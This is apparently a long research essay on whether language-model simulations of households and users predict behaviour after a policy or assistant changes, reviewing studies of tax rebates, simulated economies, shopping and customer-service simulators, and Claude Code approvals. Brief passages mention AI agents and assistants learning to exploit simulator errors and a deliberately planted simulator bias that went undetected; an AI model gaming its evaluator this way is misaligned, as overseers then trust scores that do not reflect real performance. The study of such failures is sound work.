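Huang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn about policy responses from data that contained none. They fine-tuned two open Qwen models on 100,702 examples, all from the ordinary tasks. One model had 4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the other had 27 billion. They scored both single answers and the average of 16 answers to the same prompt. The table gives errors relative to the no-change forecast, so 1 means an error equal to that forecast's.

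| Model | Ordinary tasks, one answer | Ordinary tasks, average of 16 | Policy-response tasks, one answer | Policy-response tasks, average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, before training | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| 4 billion, after training | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| 27 billion, before training | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 27 billion, after training | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
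| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | – | 0.86 | – |

The paper concludes that the improvements carry over to policy-response tasks. This is true for the smaller model, whose error fell from 1.43 to 1.30 with single answers and to 1.13 with averaging. Its predictions of categories such as job status also improved. But an error of 1.13 is still 13% higher than the error from assuming that nothing changes, so a government would have been better off without the model's numbers.

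The larger model's error on single answers rose from 1.04 to 1.18 after training. Some of this rise is probably noise, because training on real outcomes teaches a model to imitate their spread, including the occasional $20,000 quarter, so any one answer can be far off. Averaging the answers removes most of that noise, and the error then rises only from 1.01 to 1.03. But on the ordinary tasks, training reduced the averaged error from 0.95 to 0.87. Training therefore improved the model's predictions of ordinary behaviour but not its predictions of responses to change.

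After training and averaging, both Qwen models were slightly more accurate than Fable 5.1 on ordinary tasks but much less accurate on policy-response tasks. Someone who had seen only the ordinary results would have had no reason to prefer Fable 5.1. Lucas warned against judging models this way when he distinguished good forecasts from good policy advice.

The smaller model may still have learned some invariant relationships. With or without a rebate, most families spend roughly what they usually spend, and few people's pay doubles in a year. A weak model that learns such facts will improve on every task, but the larger model presumably knew most of them already. Neither model could learn from ordinary quarters how much of an unexpected $600 cheque a family spends, because hardly any family received one. This is Haavelmo's problem of a factor that matters a lot but barely varies in the records.

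The poor results may also come from the type of question and the way errors are scored. Some of the policy-response tasks involve shares of income, and a model trained to predict dollar amounts may do badly on them just because the type of question is unfamiliar. Relative error also becomes very large when the no-change forecast is nearly right. If a household would spend 5% of a gain and the model predicts 35%, the model's error is six times that of a forecast of zero. A few such questions could push an average above 1 even if the model did well on the rebates. Separate scores for the three real policies would show whether this happened.

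### Old policies and the training cutoff

The models' training data probably covers both payments. Economists published research in 2006 and 2013 on how households spent them, and Huang and colleagues based the two tasks on that work. Their prompts leave out the year but include four quarters of growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. A model trained on American economic history could easily identify 2001 from these numbers and the mention of a tax rebate, and might then reproduce the average response from its training data. It is less likely to reproduce what a particular 48-year-old widow in the South spent that autumn, although the survey files are public.

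To check for this kind of memory, Huang and colleagues set aside all data released after 16 February 2026, a date past most of the models' knowledge cutoffs. They found no large, systematic change in accuracy on numeric tasks. Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to June 2026, so they also looked at 454 observations from nine tasks released from July onwards and found a similar result. The models' success on ordinary tasks therefore doesn't seem to depend on having seen the answers.

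But this check can't include any of the three real policies, because their most recent records end in August 2014. The job-loss data end in 2024 at the latest. The results after the cutoff are good evidence that models can predict households they have never read about, but they provide no evidence about how well models predict people's response to a government policy introduced after training. Testing that would require a new rebate or benefit change, with predictions recorded before the survey results come out.

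Another way to rule out memorization is to use unpublished data, as *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did with a 2010 experiment on instant noodles in South Korea. Participants saw one of three brands offered with a coupon, a quantity discount, a free gift or a prize draw. They said whether they would buy noodles, which brand and how many packs.

The best language model predicted brand choices very well, with a correlation of 0.96 across brands and promotions. It is very unlikely to have seen the data, so it must have used general knowledge about shoppers and promotions. Its predictions of quantity were much worse. Moon and colleagues used the same kind of distance measure as Kolluri and colleagues, and found that the best model was 1.47 packs away from the human answers. Predicting the overall human distribution for every promotion was only 0.64 packs away. That is a demanding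 comparison, because someone running a simulation wouldn't normally have those human answers. Even so, a shop would learn little from these models about how much extra stock a promotion requires.

### A tax cut in China

In October 2018, China raised the amount of monthly wages exempt from income tax from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan and changed its tax brackets. In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated how 1,060 urban households would respond from September, when the researchers assumed families heard about the tax cut, to December. Every month, a language model was given a description of each household's finances and chose what share of its available money to spend, from 33 options. Li and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on survey answers about household finances. They also simulated perfectly rational households, which plan their spending and saving mathematically.

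They tested each method by adding the four simulated months to eight months of spending at the household's earlier rate, then comparing the total with the household's actual spending that year. They also simulated every household with and without the tax cut and calculated the difference in spending. The tax cut was worth an average of 221 yuan per household over the period.

| Method | Average error in annual spending (yuan) | Simulated effect of the tax cut on spending (yuan) |
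|---|---|---|
| Model with 9 billion parameters | 51,312 | −904 |
| Earlier spending carried forward | 52,421 | – |
| Rational households | 53,128 | +250 |
| Model with 4 billion parameters | 53,990 | +503 |
| Model with 421 million parameters | 72,430 | −2,006 |

The 9-billion-parameter model had the most accurate annual forecasts, though it beat the simple method of carrying earlier spending forward by only 2.1%. Its estimate of average spending was 79,746 yuan, while the true figure was 99,301. When its simulated households gained 221 yuan, they spent 904 yuan less. The 4-billion-parameter model's households spent more than twice what they gained.

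The annual forecasts could not have exposed these strange reactions, because a model could be completely wrong about the tax cut and still have the lowest error. The best model's average error is more than 230 times the value of the tax cut, and two-thirds of each forecast came from earlier spending, which was the same for every method.

Li and colleagues don't estimate how the tax cut affected spending, so there is no true figure to compare with the last column. In their data, households that stood to gain more from the cut increased their spending less, even after adjustment for other traits. This is only an association, but it means a negative response is possible. A fall in spending of four times the gain is still hard to believe. The menu of choices may have contributed, because each step was about 3% of a household's available money. For a household with 50,000 yuan, moving one step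 changes spending by about 1,560 yuan, seven times the average gain. But the rational households chose from the same menu and gave a plausible response, so the menu can't be the whole explanation.

The study also shows that a test on a past policy can be unreliable if the model has information about what happened next. In one experiment, Li and colleagues kept the households' finances fixed and changed only the information in the prompt. Adding a label that identified the historical policy changed the 9-billion-parameter model's choice in 16 of 128 comparisons. Adding statistics about later spending to the label changed 38 of 128. The 4-billion-parameter model's choices changed more often, in 42 and 57 comparisons respectively. A model that recognises an old policy may therefore behave differently from one that faces a new policy with the same effect on income. Li and colleagues also could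 not establish that the 1,060 households were absent from the data used to develop the models.

### Simulated economies without a real outcome

A household's response to a policy also depends on what everyone else does, because that changes wages and prices. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) simulate a whole economy of households, firms, banks and a government. They model the households with a neural network fitted to survey data, not with a language model. They trained the network on both households' choices and how those choices changed between surveys, because a network fitted only to the choices may not predict how people adjust. They then kept the network fixed and tuned the rest of the simulated economy to national statistics.

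The simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, and one-year forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. National output usually changes by only a few percent a year, so the forecasts are less impressive than they sound. Sudden turns, such as the one in 2020, were harder to predict. When Mi and colleagues supplied the pandemic's effect on working hours from the data, the model reproduced the fall in output and consumption and the rebound in 2021. This tests only how a known shock spreads through the economy.

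The researchers compared the results of their government borrowing experiment with those of another economic model instead of a real episode. The two models agreed on some short-run effects, including higher consumption and lower investment, but they could agree and still be wrong if both misjudge how people respond to borrowing. The simulated households can react to changes in their circumstances, but the rule linking circumstances to choices is still the one learned from past surveys. In another experiment, AI agents that tried out tax policies on the simulated economy achieved 10.29% higher output during a shock than agents that chose policies directly. That output was also simulated, so the agents may partly have learned to exploit errors in the model.

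Some simulated economies have even less connection to recorded outcomes. In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), 20 language-model households decide how much to work and consume, while a simple program adjusts wages and prices and a government pays everyone a basic income. Poorer households worked more and consumed less than richer ones, which Hashimoto and colleagues treat as a sign of realistic behaviour because it fits economic intuition. But the prompt states whether each household's wealth is above or below average, and a language model can reproduce how people expect the poor and the rich to behave. The pattern could therefore appear even if the model could not predict how much less people work when they receive a basic income.

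Li and colleagues ran a much larger simulation, in which 12 million artificial households decided whether to borrow for a big purchase. When the price of the purchase and the credit limit both rose from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, average spending went up by 2,887 yuan. All 2.4 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase at both limits. Li and colleagues want to compare this age pattern with older people's actual spending before anyone uses it to forecast demand.

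The language of the prompt also affected the results. In a smaller set of cases, the purchase price and credit limit rose by half, while the model and financial details stayed the same. Average spending rose by 17,148 yuan with English prompts and by 1,194 yuan with Chinese ones. The simulation alone cannot show which estimate was closer, but it could be checked against records of what borrowers did after a real change in credit limits.

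## Simulated and human users compared when the assistant changes

For a user simulator, the regime is the assistant's behaviour, which is much easier to change than a tax rate. Researchers can build two assistants, randomly assign people to one or the other, and record how people respond. Meshi and colleagues at Google did this to create ConvApparel, the set of shopping conversations used for the three simulators described earlier: one prompted, one prompted and also shown similar human conversations, and one fine-tuned.

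### A good and a bad shopping assistant

The researchers paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes by chatting with a recommender, a chatbot that suggests products. Each person had four tasks, such as finding footwear. The software randomly assigned each task to a good recommender (80% of the time) or a bad one. The researchers instructed the good one to be helpful and brief, and the bad one to misread keywords slightly, dwell on the shopper's least important requirement and bring up loosely related fun facts. The bad one's product search also worked from incomplete information.

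This produced 4,146 conversations. After each one, participants reported how they had felt at every turn. On a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction averaged 0.38 with the good recommender and 0.23 with the bad one, while frustration averaged 0.06 and 0.16, respectively.

For counterfactual validation, the researchers then built simulators using only conversations with the good recommender, had them shop with the bad one, and compared the results with how real shoppers had treated the bad one. Both simulators built from human data changed in the right direction: they showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations. They also came closer to real shoppers' behavior than the prompted simulator did.

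The table shows how far each simulator was from real users of the bad recommender, measured as the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For example, if 70% of real shoppers but only 30% of simulated ones have finished by their third message, the gap at that point is 0.40.

| Behaviour with the bad recommender | Prompt only | With similar human conversations | Fine-tuned |
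|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Stating a preference | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Number of words | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The simulator that looks up similar conversations beat the prompted simulator on 10 of the 11 behaviours, and the fine-tuned simulator did so on 9. The reverse test, in which the assistant changed from bad to good, gave a similar result, but there was only enough data to run it with the simulator that looks up conversations. None of the simulators was fully accurate. Two random groups of real shoppers differed by at most 0.10 on any of these behaviours, so a gap of 0.44 in conversation length is large.

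Leaving the bad recommender out of the fine-tuning data doesn't seem to have made the simulator less accurate. Meshi and colleagues also fine-tuned a version on the whole collection, including the bad recommender's data, and it matched that recommender's real users less closely than the first version did on eight of the 11 behaviours. Relevant data shouldn't make a simulator worse, so some of this difference is probably noise. But the result suggests that shoppers behaved in roughly the same way despite this particular change.

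I think this is because the experiment mostly changed what people were responding to, rather than their habits. Participants averaged fewer than five conversations each, only about one of them with the bad recommender, and most conversations lasted three turns or fewer. They were reacting to an odd reply on the screen, which the simulator could also read. Hardly anyone can have used the bad recommender long enough to learn to distrust it in general. ConvApparel is therefore good evidence that a simulator trained on people can apply their habits to unfamiliar replies, but it provides little evidence about whether one can predict new habits.

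The experiment also covers only one kind of bad assistant, in one domain. People might react differently to a pushy or repetitive recommender, or to an assistant that gives medical advice. The participants were paid contractors who were not spending their own money. Their frustration is hard to compare with a simulator's, because a language model judged the simulated shoppers' feelings from the transcripts. When it judged real shoppers in the same way, its ratings correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own reports (0.17), and human readers did no better. Acceptances are easier to judge from a transcript, so they are stronger evidence than the frustration ratings.

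### Recognisably simulated, but right about the change

Meshi and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to distinguish human from simulated conversations. It was right 99% of the time. On average, it gave the simulated conversations a 0.4% chance of being human.

This is compatible with the success in the counterfactual test, because a classifier needs only one reliable difference, however trivial. A much simpler classifier using only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time, so wording was enough to identify most of the simulated shoppers. Suppose simulated shoppers always write "I am looking for boots" and real shoppers usually write "boots, black". A classifier could identify every simulated shopper from the first message, even if they gave up on a bad recommender as often as people do. Under Marschak's maxim, the wording matters only if it affects what the developer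 wants to measure, for example by making the shopper easier to understand.

A simulator could also write exactly like a person but keep using the bad recommender far longer than a person would. Passing the classifier's test is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting how behaviour changes. Failing it is still a possible concern, because the classifier may be detecting differences that matter, such as conversation length.

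### Customers who make the task easier

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and human customers in tau-bench, the customer-service test described earlier. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people attempting each task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant was always GPT-5.2.

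They summarised the results in an index that averages six scores out of 100. Four scores concern behaviour: how customers write, how much information they give and when, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react when things go wrong. If real customers do something at rate $H$ and simulated customers do it at rate $M$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

For example, real customers were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o's simulated customers in 49.0%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score compares how often the assistant succeeds with real customers and with simulated ones on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the real and simulated customers' answers to a survey about the service.

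The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing groups of real people with one another gave 92.7.

Simulated customers made the assistant's job easier, mainly by being cooperative and giving information early. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number, the real customer typed only a name and ZIP code. The customer simulated by GPT-4o gave both in a full sentence and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The real conversation took eight turns and the simulated one took three. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models simulated the customer, up to 77.8% of the time.

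Simulated feedback was also too generous. GPT-5.1's ratings of the assistant were higher than real customers' by 55% of the scale's length for human-likeness and by 18% for overall score, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed. The benchmark's automatic database check can't replace these ratings, because customers considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful. The success rates above are therefore only a rough measure of whether customers got what they wanted.

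More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. The index tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's models. A likely reason is that developers train these models to be thorough, patient and polite, while realistic customers are often none of these. The study doesn't include the best models of late 2026, but it gives no reason to expect greater ability alone to solve the problem.

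Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human users. But the simulated customers now expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The index can also be a poor guide to which simulator to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, but its success rates were off by an average of 8.1 points, the same as when one group of people was compared with the others. DeepSeek-V3.1 was off by 11.9 points. This gap may partly be noise, but a developer who wants to predict success rates should still choose a simulator by its error on those rates, not by an average that also counts politeness. The score for reactions to errors counts angry words and changes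 of plan in all messages, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake, so it doesn't directly measure how customers respond to a worse assistant.

### Errors that depend on the task and the customer

A simulator's error can be small on average but large for particular tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran each of tau-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o playing both the assistant and the customer. They chose three tasks at each level of success, from zero successes to five, and gave these 18 tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

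The assistant's success rate with simulated customers averages 50% across these tasks by design. With the American participants, it was 45.2%. The average error within each level of difficulty was 15.1 points, but the overall gap was only about 5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the assistant never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with participants.

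The first of these gaps is partly an artefact of how the researchers chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks failed only by chance. Real customers would have done better on them even if the simulation were perfect. This kind of chance can't explain the second gap. The assistant succeeded on 67.8% of all the retail tasks in simulation, so if the tasks with a 60% success rate were repeated, their rate should on average rise towards 67.8%, not fall to 39%.

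The simulation's errors also differed between groups of people, averaging 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, this gap in success widened to almost 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, differences in success between countries were too small to distinguish from chance.

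These differences matter when a new assistant attracts new customers. A simulator checked against one group of users may be much less accurate for another, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Reweighting the simulated groups would not remove this error, because it relies on each group being simulated accurately.

Changing the model that plays the customer can also change the assistant's measured success rate. The same assistant's success rate across all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could mistake this increase for an improvement in the assistant.

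Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than human ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. Real customers more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who relied on the simulated failures might work on how the assistant carries out clear requests, when real customers need more help making their requests clear.

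### Models trained to imitate users

Developers can try to reduce these errors by training a simulator on real users' messages. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared two such models and 22 general-purpose ones with real WildChat users. They used 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers then grouped the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and compared the share of real and simulated users in each.

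On their measure of the difference, where 0 means identical shares, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulators differed from real users by 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best on coding, failed to reproduce terse, businesslike users and produced too many enthusiastic, grateful ones. Mixing simulators with different faults helped a little, and the difference on coding fell to 0.226 when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each played some of the users.

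Some of the measured gap may come from the change of assistant rather than from flaws in the simulators. The real users talked to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, a much newer model. If people give curt orders to a weak assistant but have longer discussions with a strong one, even a perfect simulator would differ from the old logs. Comparing the two sets of real users can't reveal this effect, because both sets used the old assistants. To separate the two causes, researchers would need conversations between real users and Qwen3.5.

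The ranking of simulators also changes with the task. HumanLM-opinion, one of the models trained to imitate users, was almost level with the best on WildChat coding but came last of the 31 in the customer-service study, with an index of 46.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much better on WildChat than in the customer-service study. UserLM-8b, the model from *Flipping the Dialogue*, had the best result on writing, but its training data overlaps with the test. When playing a customer, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Training a model to imitate the style of ordinary chats evidently doesn't teach it to follow a customer's detailed private instructions.

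Training can work well when the data match the use. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, fine-tuned a small model on messages to a conversational search engine. They then repeatedly generated new messages, kept the ones that a classifier scored as most human-like, and trained the model on those. After this training, classifiers did no better than chance at telling its messages from human ones. No prompt they tried came close. Simulated users can therefore be much harder to detect than in ConvApparel, where detection was nearly perfect. However, the human messages in *AutoSim* came from the organisers of a search competition, not from ordinary customers.

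This realism changed the result of an evaluation. On a difficult set of 116 questions, the human queries found nothing relevant 86% of the time. In those cases, the prompted simulator's query found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned simulator's. Search quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 with the human queries, 0.15 with the prompted simulator and 0.03 with the fine-tuned one. A company that required a score of at least 0.05 would have wrongly approved the search engine if it had relied on the prompted simulator. Telling the simulator to write short queries removed only part of the error. On an easier set of questions, none of the simulators had a detectable bias, so testing only on easy questions would have missed the problem.

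### When the wrong assistant wins

When a simulator is used to compare two assistants, equal errors on both cancel out, just as they do for the two groups in an experiment. But if the errors favor the worse assistant by more than the better one's real lead, the worse assistant scores higher.

In this invented example, assistant A is good at asking for missing details. It succeeds with 75% of complete requests and 65% of incomplete ones. Assistant B succeeds with 85% of complete requests but only 45% of incomplete ones. Half of real customers make a complete request. One simulator overstates each assistant's success rate by 10 points. Another simulates customers who give too much information, so 90% of their requests are complete.

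| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 70% | 65% | A |
| Simulator that adds 10 points to both | 80% | 75% | A |
| Simulator with 90% complete requests | 74% | 81% | B |

The second simulator has the same average error as the first, but it reverses the ranking because it is 4 points too high for A and 16 points too high for B. It could still rank them correctly with some error, because A stays ahead as long as fewer than two-thirds of simulated requests are complete.

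The studies suggest that the bias in simulations depends on the assistant. Simulated customers reveal too much too early, and the errors vary with the difficulty of the task and with who the customers are. Two assistants rarely cope equally well with missing information, hard tasks or unfamiliar dialects, so the error probably differs between them. This is an inference, because people used only one assistant in each of the two customer-service studies, so neither study could show whether simulated users would reverse people's ranking of two assistants. ConvApparel had two assistants, but one was deliberately bad, which made the ranking too easy to be a useful test.

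Studies with more assistants suggest that rankings are often roughly right. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares ratings from real and simulated users of 18 assistants for maths tutoring and writing documents. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that its simulators' rankings correlated at about 0.70 with human judgements when the simulators had profiles of the users. If simulated ratings differed from human ones only by a constant amount, the correlation would be 1. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues found that, on the 909 human conversations from SimulatorArena, their trained simulators' ratings tracked people's ratings better than those of prompted simulators of every size.

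Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested rankings of 12 search systems, using official judgements of which passages were relevant. Their simulated users put about 83% of the pairs of systems in the right order for one year's data and about 95% for each of the next two. Among the six closest systems in the first year, the order was not clearly better than chance. When the researchers added two real competition entries, the simulated users ranked one of them tenth out of 14, although it should have been third. The simulated users only rated search results and did not hold conversations, and their rankings were just as good without a described personality. The test therefore measures a model's ability to judge relevance more than its ability to act like a user.

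Simulated rankings are most trustworthy when one assistant is much better than another. But developers usually compare two versions of the same assistant, where the real difference may be a few points. A modest difference between the simulator's errors on the two versions could then reverse their ranking.

The usual quality checks may miss a simulated user's bias towards one assistant. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told simulated users to excuse one assistant's mistakes and give it warmer feedback. This changed the assistants' scores and ranks, but none of three existing sets of checks detected the bias. Because the researchers planted this bias, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises naturally. It could arise when the same model plays both the user and the assistant, since earlier research has found that language models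 tend to favour their own output.

They also planted an error that closely resembles the one Lucas described. Developers often write a simulated user's profile from a real conversation. If the real user was unhappy with a poor assistant, the profile may describe someone who is hard to please, which turns a reaction to the old assistant into a permanent trait. The simulated user then keeps complaining to a new assistant that does everything right. In the experiment, this error slightly reduced agreement with the correct ranking, and the existing checks did detect it. A developer could also look for it by giving the simulated user a faultless assistant and seeing whether the complaints stop.

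A simulator that behaves more like real users doesn't necessarily rank assistants more accurately. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real work sessions, and the most realistic simulator was not the most accurate at ranking assistants. In another test, they ended simulated conversations before the simulated users could check the work. This made the simulation look more realistic on some measures, because the simulated users had talked for longer than real ones when their conversations weren't cut short.

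Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many assistants, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. I would use most of the human trials for assistants with similar simulated scores and for tasks where customers are likely to leave out information. Human trials matter more if the developer also trains the assistant on simulated reactions, because the assistant can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. But people paid to finish a task may keep using an assistant that real customers would abandon.

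## Records of real use: how people adapt and when they leave

The Lucas critique matters for user simulators only if people behave differently when an assistant changes. If they sent the same messages to every assistant, a developer could safely test a new one on old logs.

### Better images from rewritten prompts

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested this with programs that turn prompts into images. They gave each of 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it, with a bonus for the best fifth. They randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without telling them which they had. They scored each prompt by how closely its images resembled the target.

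The DALL-E 3 group scored 0.0164 higher on this measure, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Jahani and colleagues then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model.

| Prompts written by | Run on | Gain over DALL-E 2 users on DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (indistinguishable from zero) |

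Prompts written for DALL-E 2 produced about 51% of the improvement when run on DALL-E 3. The rest came from people writing different prompts, which were 24% longer on average. The extra description didn't help with DALL-E 2, so its users had little reason to write it and their logs don't contain it. A developer who replayed those logs on DALL-E 3 would have missed about half of the gain. The exact split is uncertain because the data fit an adaptation effect anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015.

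A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. This removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, often because GPT-4 added details that weren't in the target picture. GPT-4's rewrites were meant to improve the prompts, not to imitate people, but they clearly differed from what people learned to write.

A user simulator might do better than replayed logs, because the participants could only have adapted to the images on their screens, and a simulator could be given the same images. So the experiment is stronger evidence against replaying logs than against simulating users. It also covers only one change of model and a session of at most 25 minutes, which is too short for people to form lasting habits.

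### Habits that settle and then change

People adapt less over longer periods than one might expect. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. They separated the task in each request from its phrasing, such as "can you" or "I need". After about five conversations, regular users had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request, although they kept bringing new tasks. People who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

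Such stable habits make a simulator look reliable as long as the assistant stays the same. But when 246 of the users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a newcomer's. This fits the Lucas critique, but these users chose to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of work to do. Zhu and colleagues also compared the change in phrasing across the switch with the change over the last few conversations before it. Those conversations were closer together in time, so some of the difference might have appeared without a new model. The same comparison for people who stayed with GPT-3.5 would show how much of it to expect without a switch.

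The direction in which habits will change is also hard to predict. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of prompts that left the chatbot to infer the requested action rose by 14.9 percentage points. But *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that later prompts tended to be longer and contain more explicit formatting instructions. Both could be true if people stop stating the obvious and start adding details that a better model can use. Some of the change may also come from new users. Either way, a developer can't update an old simulator just by making its messages shorter.

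### Rising standards

People can also change how they judge an assistant that has stayed the same. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote.

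Relative judgements were steadier. In 2024, among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end of the period as at the start. A simulator trained on votes from 2023 might therefore still pick the better of two answers in 2024 but too readily judge both good enough. This suggests simulated comparisons go out of date more slowly than simulated ratings.

Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose because AI in general got better. If so, the conditions that shape a user's ratings include rival assistants as well as the one being tested. The votes can't prove this, because the average quality of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate over time, and other influences may have done the same. Harder questions could also lower satisfaction, but the trend was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts.

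A developer can measure this drift by keeping an unchanged assistant in every round of human testing. For 18 frequently judged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting, for each model, the drift measured on pairs without it reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

### Weeks and months of use

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that studies usually measure trust and reliance right after people have used an AI. The few longer studies often find changes over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. A simulated user that starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones would miss these changes. Trust can also grow in some respects but not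 others. The users in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) came to see AI as more reliable but stayed wary where it put their data at risk.

Reliance is harder to measure. In an experiment reported in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 89 people used an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, mostly to talk about personal matters. They grew more attached to it but reported no measurable increase in dependency. Self-reports may miss such an increase, because people often don't notice how much they rely on AI for personal judgements, according to *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that people's use of AI for these judgements grew between 2023 and 2026, both in 68,000 prompts from public collections and in the chat histories of 52 people. Each history follows one person, so new users can't explain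 the growth within them, although 52 volunteers may not be typical.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, measured performance instead. For a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, first alone, then after discussing them with an AI, then alone again on new items. The AI raised their accuracy by 21% while they used it. By week four, their unaided accuracy on the new items had fallen by 15.3%, but their accuracy before each AI session hadn't changed significantly. Everyone used the AI, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. Before the study, the researchers also removed the items that the AI misclassified. This gave people little reason to distrust it, so the study can't show whether people check more when an assistant makes more mistakes, as they did in the earlier invented example.

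Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, come closer to measuring how much people check. Claude Code can ask permission before each action or go ahead automatically. New users let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users may have learned to trust it, but the product also improved over the same period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that when it did ask, users approved 97% of requests. A careful user would also approve a request that looked safe, so this rate doesn't show that users had stopped checking.

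Anthropic cited the 97% figure as a sign that reviewing requests can become a habit, and made automatic approval the default on most plans. The old records therefore predate the current default, and a simulator trained on them would still portray users as expecting to be asked for approval.

### A test against real purchases

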